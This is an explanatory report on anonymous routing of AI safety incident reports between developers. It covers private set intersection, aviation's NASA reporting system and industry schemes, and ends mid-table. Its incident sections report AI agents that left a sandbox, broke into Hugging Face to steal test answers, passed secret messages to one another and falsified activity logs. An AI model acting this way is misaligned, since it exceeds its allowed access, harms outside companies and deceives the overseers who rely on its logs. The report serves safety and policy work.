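# Anonymous routing of safety incident reports among AI developers: what private set intersection and anonymous credentials can and cannot guarantee

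## The problem: reaching a peer who has seen the same failure, without names

Anonymous incident routing means sending an engineer's description of a safety failure to engineers at other companies who have seen the same failure, without either side learning who the other is. Two families of cryptographic tools are most directly relevant. Private set intersection lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists except, usually, their sizes. An anonymous credential is a certificate that lets its holder prove a fact, such as membership in a group, without revealing which holder is proving it. Cryptographers developed both for other purposes, and AI companies have recently gained a reason to use them.

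Suppose an engineer at one of six AI developers runs a cyber test in which a model must break into a practice target inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The model leaves the sandbox and begins probing machines that belong to somebody else. The engineer, here called the reporter, wants to know whether anyone at the other five developers has seen this, what set it off there, and what stopped it. A peer is an engineer at another developer who may have seen the same failure. Suppose also that the six developers share a vocabulary of 400 incident labels, such as "sandbox escape in a cyber test", and that each engineer keeps a private list of the labels that fit what they have seen. The reporter wants to ask, and the peer wants to answer, without anyone learning who they are.

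The six developers are invented, but the failure is real. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, describes AI agents that broke out of testing environments and got into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some peers therefore did not know they had had an incident, and no matching protocol can help there, because an incident that nobody has noticed gets no label. Near misses are shared even less. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026), expects them to be the most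 valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

### Four jobs

The task has four parts. The sender has to prove membership, so that the peer knows the message comes from an engineer at one of the six developers and not from a reporter's rival or a stranger. The labels on two lists have to be matched. A network has to carry the messages in both directions. Finally, a person has to read the report.

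Each job can fail while the other three work. If the body that issues credentials can recognise them later, it can identify the reporter. If a central server does the matching on readable labels, its owner learns which failures are occurring across the industry, though perhaps not at which developers. The company firewall may log one workstation connecting to the service at 14:02, the same minute a report arrived. The report itself may also identify its source by mentioning test software that only one team uses.

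That last failure is easy to overlook because the standard definitions leave it out. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010), Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of the text that an attacker learns nothing about the sender from a message's content. The assumption is reasonable for studying networks, but poor for a detailed account of a model's misbehaviour written for an expert reader.

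### Who might want to know

The operator runs the servers that carry, store or match reports. The issuer checks that a person is entitled to take part and gives them the credential that proves it. The operator and the issuer are two of six possible adversaries.

| Adversary | What it has to work with | What it would like to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's employer | Staff lists, project assignments, logs from office networks and laptops | Which employee described an internal failure |
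| A dishonest peer | A valid credential and every message addressed to it | The reporter's developer or name; the labels on other people's lists |
| The operator | Stored messages, connection times, network addresses | Who writes to whom, and about what |
| The issuer | The name of everyone who applied for a credential | Which of them stands behind a given report |
| A network observer | Times and sizes of encrypted traffic | Who was sending when a report appeared |
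| A court with a subpoena | Whatever the others have kept | Any of the above, after the fact |

The rows overlap in practice. A developer that certifies its own staff is both employer and issuer, and a dishonest peer may pass everything on to a manager.

Employers have given engineers some reason to be cautious. In the opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, which backed down after press coverage. They also cite a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, but she disputes this. The three writers note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such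 a case. An engineer deciding whether to write to a rival's staff will consider the possibility of retaliation, whether or not it has been proved.

A court is an adversary that doesn't need to watch the system run, because it can collect the records others stored. The draft rules for SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing AI incidents, state that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary on the draft, infers that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members keep for one another's benefit. Governments also seek incident information. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately. The only technical defence against a court is not to hold the record, or to hold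 it in a form that its keeper cannot read.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Confidentiality concerns a message's content. If the reporter encrypts the message so that only the peer can read it, it is confidential even when the operator can see whose laptop it came from.

Pfitzmann and Hansen define a person's anonymity as not being identifiable within an anonymity set, the people who could have sent the message given all that an observer knows. The set therefore depends on the observer. To a peer who sees only a valid credential, the reporter could be any member at any of the six developers. The reporter's employer may know that only one team ran cyber tests that week, which narrows the employer's set to that team. The set never grows after the message is sent, because observers do not forget and people who join later could not have sent it.

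The number of people who could have written a report is, by itself, a poor measure of protection. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which accounts for some people being likelier authors than others but can hide the risk to one person. Suppose 300 engineers hold credentials and each is equally likely to have written a report. The entropy is log₂ 300, about 8.2 bits. If the employer has a hunch that gives one engineer a probability of one half, with the other 299 sharing the rest evenly, entropy falls to about 5.1 bits, the same as for 35 equally likely people. Adding 2,700 members to the group that shares the remaining half raises entropy to 6.8 bits but leaves the suspected engineer's probability at one half, so a system can protect its average user very well and do nothing for the obvious suspect.

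Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether the same person took two actions. Suppose the reporter sends one report in March about a sandbox escape and another in June about a model that tampered with its own logs. Thirty people could have written each one, but if only one person worked on both projects, an observer who can link the reports can identify the author. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), which collects definitions that proof-checking software can test, writes the property as P(s) | P(s) ≈ P(s) | P(t). This means that two sessions by user s, running side by side, look the same from outside as one session by s and one by another user, t.

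Unobservability is stronger still, because an observer cannot tell whether anyone sent a real message at all. If every member's laptop sends one encrypted packet an hour, nearly always an empty one, the packet that holds the reporter's message looks like the rest. The empty packets are called cover traffic. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* (2022) notes that hiding activity this way adds idle users to the anonymity set. This matters a good deal when only two or three people send real messages each month.

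### The mathematics

Nearly every protocol for these jobs uses three mathematical tools. The first is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. The only known way to recover the input from the string is to guess it, but with only 400 possible labels, anyone can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

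With a digital signature, only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An issuer could sign a certificate that reads "engineer at one of the six developers", and every peer could check it. But an ordinary certificate is the same string of bits each time its holder shows it, so any two uses can be linked, and the issuer can recognise the string it signed.

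The third piece is exponentiation in a group, a collection of elements in which multiplying any two gives another element of the collection. One example is the numbers from 1 to 22, multiplied as usual but keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. In this group 5⁷ = 17. Someone who knows 5 and 17 can find the exponent in a minute by trying all the possibilities. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where no publicly known method recovers a well-chosen exponent on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

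Unlike an ordinary hash, this operation lets two people each apply a secret exponent, in either order, and get the same result. For example, say they work modulo 23, and the first person's exponent is 7 and the second's is 3. Starting from 5, the first gets 5⁷ = 17 and the second turns that into 17³ = 14. In the other order, the second gets 5³ = 10 and the first turns that into 10⁷ = 14. Whoever knows an exponent can also undo it. The exponent 15 cancels the exponent 3, so 14¹⁵ = 17, which is 5 with only the first person's exponent applied. Two parties can thus scramble an item together, and either can later remove their own layer, without revealing their exponents to each other.

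"Infeasible to undo" is an assumption about what people and machines can do, and it can become false over time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. This matters to someone reporting an incident, who may need the secret kept for a whole career, because an eavesdropper who records the traffic now could decrypt it years later.

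### What a security proof promises

Cryptographers define exactly what a protocol should do by imagining a perfectly honest go-between. Each participant privately gives the go-between an input. The go-between computes an agreed result, gives each participant the part they are due, and forgets the rest. A proof of security shows that the real protocol, which has no go-between, reveals no more than the imaginary go-between would.

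The usual method is to construct a simulator, a procedure that receives only one participant's input and output and produces a fake record of the whole exchange. If the participant cannot tell the fake record from a real one, then the participant learns nothing from the real one beyond the output, because the simulator never had the other side's secrets.

The proof therefore doesn't cover what the output itself reveals. Suppose the output is "both lists contain *sandbox escape in a cyber test*", and the peer already knows that only one rival ran such tests in the spring. The peer then knows where the reporter works, even though the protocol is sound and the theorem holds.

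Some proofs also cover only participants who follow the protocol, though these participants may study every message they receive. Others cover participants who cheat by sending malformed messages or stopping partway. Even these proofs do not ensure that participants are honest about their inputs. The imaginary go-between would accept a list of all 400 labels from a peer who has seen none of the failures, and that peer would learn the reporter's entire list. A proof may also assume that certain parties, such as the operator and the issuer, do not pool what they know, which depends on contracts and the people involved.

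### What exists so far

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is a research agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues write that failures one organisation discovers often stay unknown to others until they recur. The projects they propose include "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms", which would use anonymisation, aggregation and access control to let organisations share details without exposing proprietary information. These mechanisms are meant chiefly to protect the company's secrets. The reporter in the example also needs protection from the company, which is harder to provide.

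The vocabulary of 400 labels does not exist either. Gekker and colleagues call an incident taxonomy a prerequisite for nearly all the other work, and MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that existing channels use incompatible taxonomies.

As of early December 2026, no working system that matches anonymous engineers across AI developers has come to light. Neighbouring fields have parts of such a system. For example, *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) applies private matching among several parties to attacks on computer networks. The nearest proposal for AI incidents is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which an industry alliance put out for comment on 4 August 2026. The announcement, Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes confidential reporting of incidents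 and near misses but mentions neither anonymous reporters nor cryptographic matching. It cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent.

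## Reporting through a trusted operator: NASA's aviation system and the AI schemes of 2025 and 2026

Aviation faced a version of this problem in 1974. That December 1, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

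NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 to close that gap. NASA learns each reporter's name and promises not to keep it, and the reporter's protection depends on that promise. A cryptographic design has to improve on this arrangement, which is easy to explain and has lasted fifty years.

### Why NASA runs it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first tried to collect the reports itself. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's 1975 programme had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA as custodian. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences.

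NASA receives the reports, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons, while the FAA pays for the programme and offers limited immunity to those who report. NASA funds the director's post, however, which NASA (2017) describes as a way of assuring independence and confidentiality.

### What happens to a report

Anyone may file a report by filling in an online form or mailing a paper one. Most reporters are pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. The top of the form, called the ID strip, has the reporter's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, describes what happens after a report is filed.

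Staff stamp the report with the date and time. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has authority to fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. After a 2023 alert about its markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it nearer the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active area.

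The analysts also match reports of the same event by reading them, and combine those reports into one record. Some reports go on to full analysis, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then mails the ID strip back to the reporter and erases its electronic copy. Analysts also remove or generalize names, dates and times in the rest of the report, as NASA's *UAS Safety* explains. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

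The returned strip is also the reporter's evidence. Under the FAA's advisory circular on the system, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
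- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

If NASA has kept its promise, it has by then discarded the name and can no longer identify the pilot. Only the pilot can supply that proof, so pilots can identify themselves when it helps them.

NASA received an average of about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, quoted the programme's director, Linda Connell, as saying that NASA had never violated confidentiality in 36 years and 1 million reports. Connell was speaking for the operator, and more than half of all the reports have arrived since then. Still, a pilot whom the FAA punished because of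 a leaked report would have had good reason to complain.

ASRS's success hasn't carried over easily to other industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting in nine industries and call ASRS the gold standard among voluntary systems run by an agency that is not a regulator. NASA also runs a version of it for US railroads, with the same promise of confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. So a trustworthy operator is not enough to persuade companies to join. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, so Wei and Heim doubt they would be more willing than railroads.

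### Three schemes for AI

AI companies and researchers have borrowed parts of NASA's arrangement. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement among large developers. The SAFE draft that the Linux Foundation announced would bind a wider group of organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an online form that can send one report to many organisations.

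| Scheme | Who reports | Who reads | Anonymity for a person | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Any individual | NASA's analysts, then the public in edited form | The operator knows the name, then discards it | Running since 1976 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other member companies | No channel for individuals described | Pilot with six companies, expansion planned (May 2026) |
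| SAFE | Mainly member organisations | The exchange, affected organisations, sometimes the public | Reports are confidential; none offered to individual staff | Draft open for comment (August 2026) |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations that the reporter selects | Reporter may leave out their name | Public demo that delivers to a few organisations (July 2026) |

The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The information they share must fall into one of three categories: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at acting autonomously. A model that left its sandbox would probably fit the third category. Recipients may use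 the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's undated progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the material exchanged. The Forum says that members' models became safer as a result, but gives no figures.

For near misses, the Forum prefers this kind of voluntary exchange to compulsory reports. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a legal duty to report. The agreement protects the companies' intellectual property and keeps them within competition law, but it doesn't help an engineer whose managers don't want to disclose an incident.

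According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE's members would have to report when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials.

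SAFE names NASA's ASRS as its model but resembles it only in part. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. ASRS, by contrast, relies mainly on what people choose to write. The FAA also offers ASRS reporters immunity, though not for accidents, whereas SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a legal protection for those who disclose. The logs that SAFE members would have to preserve may well show which engineer set up the test, and TinyFish's commentary pointed out that a court could ask for them.

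SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the guidelines. By 4 August the alliance behind SAFE had more than 120 member organisations, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed incidents of the type that SAFE is meant to collect. Unless they join, the scheme could end up like the railroads' system.

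FLARE-AI is the closest of the three to routing by incident label. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. A yes to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending such material can be a crime. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients. If the report names a specific model, for example, the suggestions include that model's developer, security agencies and incident databases.

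By default, FLARE-AI's server stores nothing, and a reporter can download the finished file and send it themselves. This protects reporters better than a promise to delete, because there is no central file to steal or subpoena, although each recipient still has a copy. Such protection is unusual. Only three of the 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's vulnerability programme, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database.

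FLARE-AI would still not connect the engineer in the six-developer example directly with a peer. It suggests recipients based on whose model has the flaw, so an engineer who saw the same failure in another company's model would hear of it only if the reporter thought to add that company. Even then, the report would go to the company's official address rather than to the engineer. Anyone can file without giving a name, so the recipient cannot tell whether an unnamed report came from a rival's engineer or a prankster.

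### What the law did not require

The breach of Hugging Face tested whether legal duties would get incidents reported without a trusted operator. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the sequence of events. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off, inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had been responsible. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its tests, so for some days each company had only part of the information about the incident.

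California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws. Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. In the fourth, a model must use deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It was arguable whether the July incident met each of these conditions. The public did not know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. The test was meant to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. The greater risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited.

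At a hearing on 10 August, a state official, Jonathan Snow, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings from an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, and that about 1,200 had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. This evidence bears directly on whether there was deception. Arnold and Llerena had already objected that the law requires a company to judge such evidence before it knows whether it must report, when a reporting law should produce that evidence.

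OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But a lower threshold alone would not put engineers in touch with one another. SB 53 exempts incident reports by companies and their employees from public records requests, and the reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly redacted (CalMatters, 2025). GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, but EU rules do not require developers to share lessons with one another routinely. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and failures during internal testing, and ensure that the lessons reach other developers. Even if legislators adopted all of these recommendations, the reporting company would decide what its report said.

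A duty to report can coexist with protection for the person who reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with mandatory removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the reporter. The paper suggests that similar protections could accompany the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires.

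### Why an engineer might want to stay anonymous

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

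The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their joint letter, the researchers say that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they also say they fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

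OpenAI's statement did not identify the information or the policy, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the employer decided what counted as sensitive, and these people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved handling information in work with outsiders. Balesni lost his even though he had edited his material carefully.

The company's side of the dispute also raises a difficulty for anonymous systems. An employer has a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets and unpatched flaws from its competitors, and a channel that protects the identity of people who send careful warnings would also protect someone who sent a stolen design document. A pilot's report of a misread chart reveals little of commercial value, but the details of an AI incident that would most help another developer, such as how the sandbox was set up, may be the ones the company considers confidential.

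Removing names would not reassure everyone. Wei and Heim found in research on other industries that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason people do not report, and that this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous.

### The case for a trusted operator

Wei and Heim distinguish confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name and withholds it, from anonymous reporting, in which the recipient never learns it. Under confidential reporting, the operator can call the reporter with questions. The incidents of July 2026 show why that is useful. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through an unknown software flaw. According to SiliconANGLE, the models in Anthropic's incident attacked outside targets because a configuration error had left their tests connected to the internet. Both reports might carry the label "sandbox escape in a cyber test".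 An analyst who could ask each reporter one question would soon learn that OpenAI needed a software patch and Anthropic needed to check its settings. An automatic match on the label would put the two engineers in touch, but they would have to discover the difference themselves.

The operator can also filter reports, though NASA's filtering is limited. *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify or validate the reports it receives. Its analysts can judge whether an account is plausible, compare it with other accounts of the same event and call the reporter, but they do not carry out an investigation. Knowing reporters' names helps against one kind of abuse. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how somebody could submit crafted reports and combine them with published totals to work out a competitor's incident. An operator who sees forty reports from the same address can discard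 them. A system without names has to limit each member's reports some other way.

Perhaps the best argument for a trusted operator is that reporters know their own workplace too well to notice everything in their account that points to it. The operator can ask whether other companies use the same test software, and cut the reference to it if they don't. Pustozerova and colleagues would go further and replace the narrative with categories broad enough that each contains several reports, though they admit that broad categories lose distinctions that matter. Such categories are harder to form with six developers than with a whole aviation industry.

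### The case against

Even if an operator promises to delete reporters' names, they are exposed until it does. In 2023 NASA received about 408 reports per working day. If every report waited the full five days for its first screening, about 2,000 would be in the queue with names attached, and those sent on for full analysis would keep them longer. A court order or break-in during that time could expose all of these names. An AI scheme would have a much shorter queue, but each name in it would be more useful to an employer looking for one particular person.

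The reporter also cannot check that the deletion happened. NASA returns the ID strip by mail, which shows that it no longer has that piece of paper, but not that nobody made a copy or that no backup of the electronic form exists. After fifty years, pilots have reason to believe NASA. A new organisation serving AI engineers would have to ask for their trust without such a history.

Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting flaws in one place also creates a target for attackers, who may want to exploit those not yet fixed rather than learn names. A database of working sandbox escapes would need to withstand AI agents as well as people, since agents have already broken into Hugging Face to get test answers.

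Funders can also put pressure on an operator, without a court order or a break-in. NASA's programme depends on money from the FAA. Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some in aviation feared cuts when NASA asked for comments on the programme in June 2025, though his association had heard that the request was part of a routine review. An operator paid by six AI developers would depend on the companies its reporters fear most. Those companies could cut its budget or ask it to reveal a little more about a report that embarrassed them.

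Immunity is the hardest part of NASA's arrangement to copy. It works because the FAA, which has the power to punish, agrees not to use it. AI engineers mainly worry about their employers, who could still dismiss them even if a regulator waived punishment. In aviation, airlines run their own reporting programmes alongside NASA's, usually with the employees' union as a partner. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators. Wei and Heim observe that unions are virtually non-existent in the AI industry. Six developers could jointly promise not to look for or punish reporters, but engineers would have nobody with standing comparable to a union's to hold them to it.

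Cryptography can reduce what the operator has to be trusted with, but it also takes away some of what NASA's analysts rely on. An operator cannot remove identifying details from a report it cannot read, or phone an author whose name it never learns.

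## Private set intersection: how it works, and what contact discovery taught about guessing

Cryptography can take over matching more completely than any other part of a trusted operator's work. NASA's analysts have to read two reports to see that they describe the same event. With private set intersection (PSI), the reporter's and the peer's computers compare their lists of incident labels directly, and no third party sees either list. PSI takes little computation, and its security proofs are sound. But everyone knows the 400 possible labels, so a dishonest participant can ask about all of them. Messaging services have the same problem with phone numbers, and researchers have measured how well their defences work.

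### Two lists and two secret exponents

Suppose the reporter and the peer each have two labels, with one label in common. A public hash function turns each label into a number, and the arithmetic is again modulo 23. The shared label hashes to 4, the reporter's other label to 9 and the peer's other label to 13. The reporter picks the secret exponent 3, and the peer picks the secret exponent 7.

1. The reporter raises 4 and 9 to the power 3 and sends the results, 18 and 16.
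2. The peer raises 4 and 13 to the power 7 and sends the results, 8 and 9.
3. The peer raises the reporter's numbers to the power 7, which gives 6 and 18, and returns them in the same order. The reporter raises the peer's numbers to the power 3, which gives 6 and 16.
4. The reporter compares the two results. The number 6 is in both, in first place among the returned numbers, so the reporter's first label is on the peer's list.

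The shared label becomes 6 in either order because 4³ˣ⁷ and 4⁷ˣ³ are the same number. The labels that only one side holds become 18 and 16, which match nothing. (Some numbers turn up in two roles here only because the group is so small.)

Because the exponent is secret, the peer can't look the labels up as it could with plain hashes. The 18 that the reporter sent is 4³, but it is also 13⁴ and 9¹⁰, so by itself it could represent any of the three labels. Two numbers together reveal more because the same exponent produced both. A peer who could compute exponents could try pairs of labels until it found one exponent that produced both numbers. In a large group, only the true pair would almost always fit. The proof therefore rests on an assumption closely related to the earlier one that nobody can recover the exponents.

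An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) follows the same steps, but one exponent is a server's long-term key. If the key is 7 and the reporter hides 4 as 4³ = 18, the server returns 18⁷ = 6. The reporter then cancels the 3 with the exponent 15 and gets 6¹⁵ = 8. This is 4⁷, the label scrambled under the server's key, computed without revealing the 4 to the server or the 7 to the reporter. If the server has published its own labels in scrambled form, as 8 and 9, the reporter finds the 8 among them. The server can prepare that list once and reuse it for every query, as *DATASHARENETWORK* (Lueks, Ledésert and colleagues, 2020) does in a search tool for journalists.

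An OPRF also limits how an outsider can guess. Somebody who steals a list of plain hashes can test guesses offline for as long as they like. If the list is scrambled under a key, they must query the key's holder for each guess, and the holder can count queries and refuse them. The key's holder can still test guesses without limit. If members uploaded scrambled labels to an operator that also held the key, the operator could scramble all 400 labels and read every list.

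### What the proof covers

*Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* (Rosulek and Trieu, 2021) defines the guarantee through an honest go-between of the kind described earlier. The go-between takes a list X from the sender and a list Y from the receiver. It stops if either list exceeds an agreed length. Otherwise it gives the receiver X ∩ Y, the items on both lists, and gives the sender nothing. The definition sets a separate length limit for a receiver who cheats, so the proof does not show that a cheating receiver is held to the same limit as an honest one.

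Most protocols also reveal how long each list is, since each side can count the numbers it receives. If most members have three labels and one has forty, the length alone singles that member out. Padding every list with random entries to a fixed length hides the real length but adds some computation and traffic.

Other versions reveal less. If the peer shuffles the reporter's numbers before returning them in step 3, the reporter learns how many labels match but not which. A protocol can also reveal only a single bit, such as whether the lists share any labels. That would be enough for two engineers to make first contact, and they could then discuss the details over an encrypted channel.

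### Forty years of falling costs

*A More Efficient Cryptographic Matchmaking Protocol* (Meadows, 1986) described how two people who distrust each other could check whether they held matching credentials, and reveal them only if they did. *Matching Secrets in the Absence of a Continuously Available Trusted Authority* (Meadows and Mutchler, 1987) based such a protocol on the difficulty of recovering exponents, and needed a trusted third party only when users signed up. Rosulek and Trieu trace the extension to whole lists to Huberman, Franklin and Hogg in 1999, and call their own version one of the few significant improvements in the two decades since.

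That version resists participants who break the rules, and it needs about 512 bits of communication per item. Comparing two lists padded to 400 labels would therefore take about 26 kilobytes. The main competitors rely on oblivious transfer, a technique that does a fixed number of slow operations at the start so that the rest are fast. On a fast network, they become faster than Rosulek and Trieu's method somewhere between 500 and 1,000 items, so the older idea of secret exponents works best for a vocabulary of 400 labels.

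Much larger lists are practical too. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) reports that when several parties each held 262,144 items and all followed the rules, the protocol took 0.80 to 1.38 seconds, depending on the number of parties. A version that withstands rule-breakers took 2.01 to 4.53 seconds. For six developers with a few hundred labels, network delays would be more noticeable than the time spent on cryptography.

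### Asking about every label

A dishonest peer can enter all 400 labels and get the reporter's entire list in one run, even if the protocol has a security proof. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* warns that when there are few possible items, a malicious client can recover the server's whole set, even in the version that reveals only the number of matches.

The attack takes almost no computing time. In an experiment on AirDrop, described below, an iPhone 12 needed about a third of a millisecond to prepare each entry, so it could prepare the full vocabulary in about 0.13 seconds. A complete list can identify its owner, just as two linked reports can, because there are about 83 billion possible lists of five labels. The attack also works in the other direction, so a dishonest reporter can find out which failures a rival's engineers have seen, which the rival may regard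 as a trade secret.

Phone numbers are a good test of the possible defences because the number of possibilities is limited but far larger than 400. When someone installs a messaging app, the app checks which numbers in the phone's address book belong to other users, a process called contact discovery. Like label matching, it has to answer legitimate queries about a known set of possible entries without letting anyone query the whole set.

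In *All the Numbers are US*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2021) first tested whether hashing phone numbers protects them from the service that receives the hashes. They counted 118 billion possible mobile numbers worldwide. With a precomputed table of 24 gigabytes, an ordinary desktop computer recovered more than 99.99% of hashed numbers, at 52 milliseconds each. Deliberately slow hash functions can make recovering phone numbers millions of times slower, but they would do little to protect labels. A graphics card computes only 2.6 hashes a second with one such function, Argon2, but would still get through 400 labels in about two and a half minutes.

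They then attacked from the outside, as ordinary users of three messengers, by asking about as many US mobile numbers as each service allowed.

| Service | Accounts and time | US numbers checked | Users found | Limit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 25 accounts, 34 days | About 50 million, a tenth of the total | 5 million | 60,000 a day was safe; heavier use led to bans |
| Signal | 100 accounts, 25 days | All 505.7 million | 2.5 million | About 200,000 a day |
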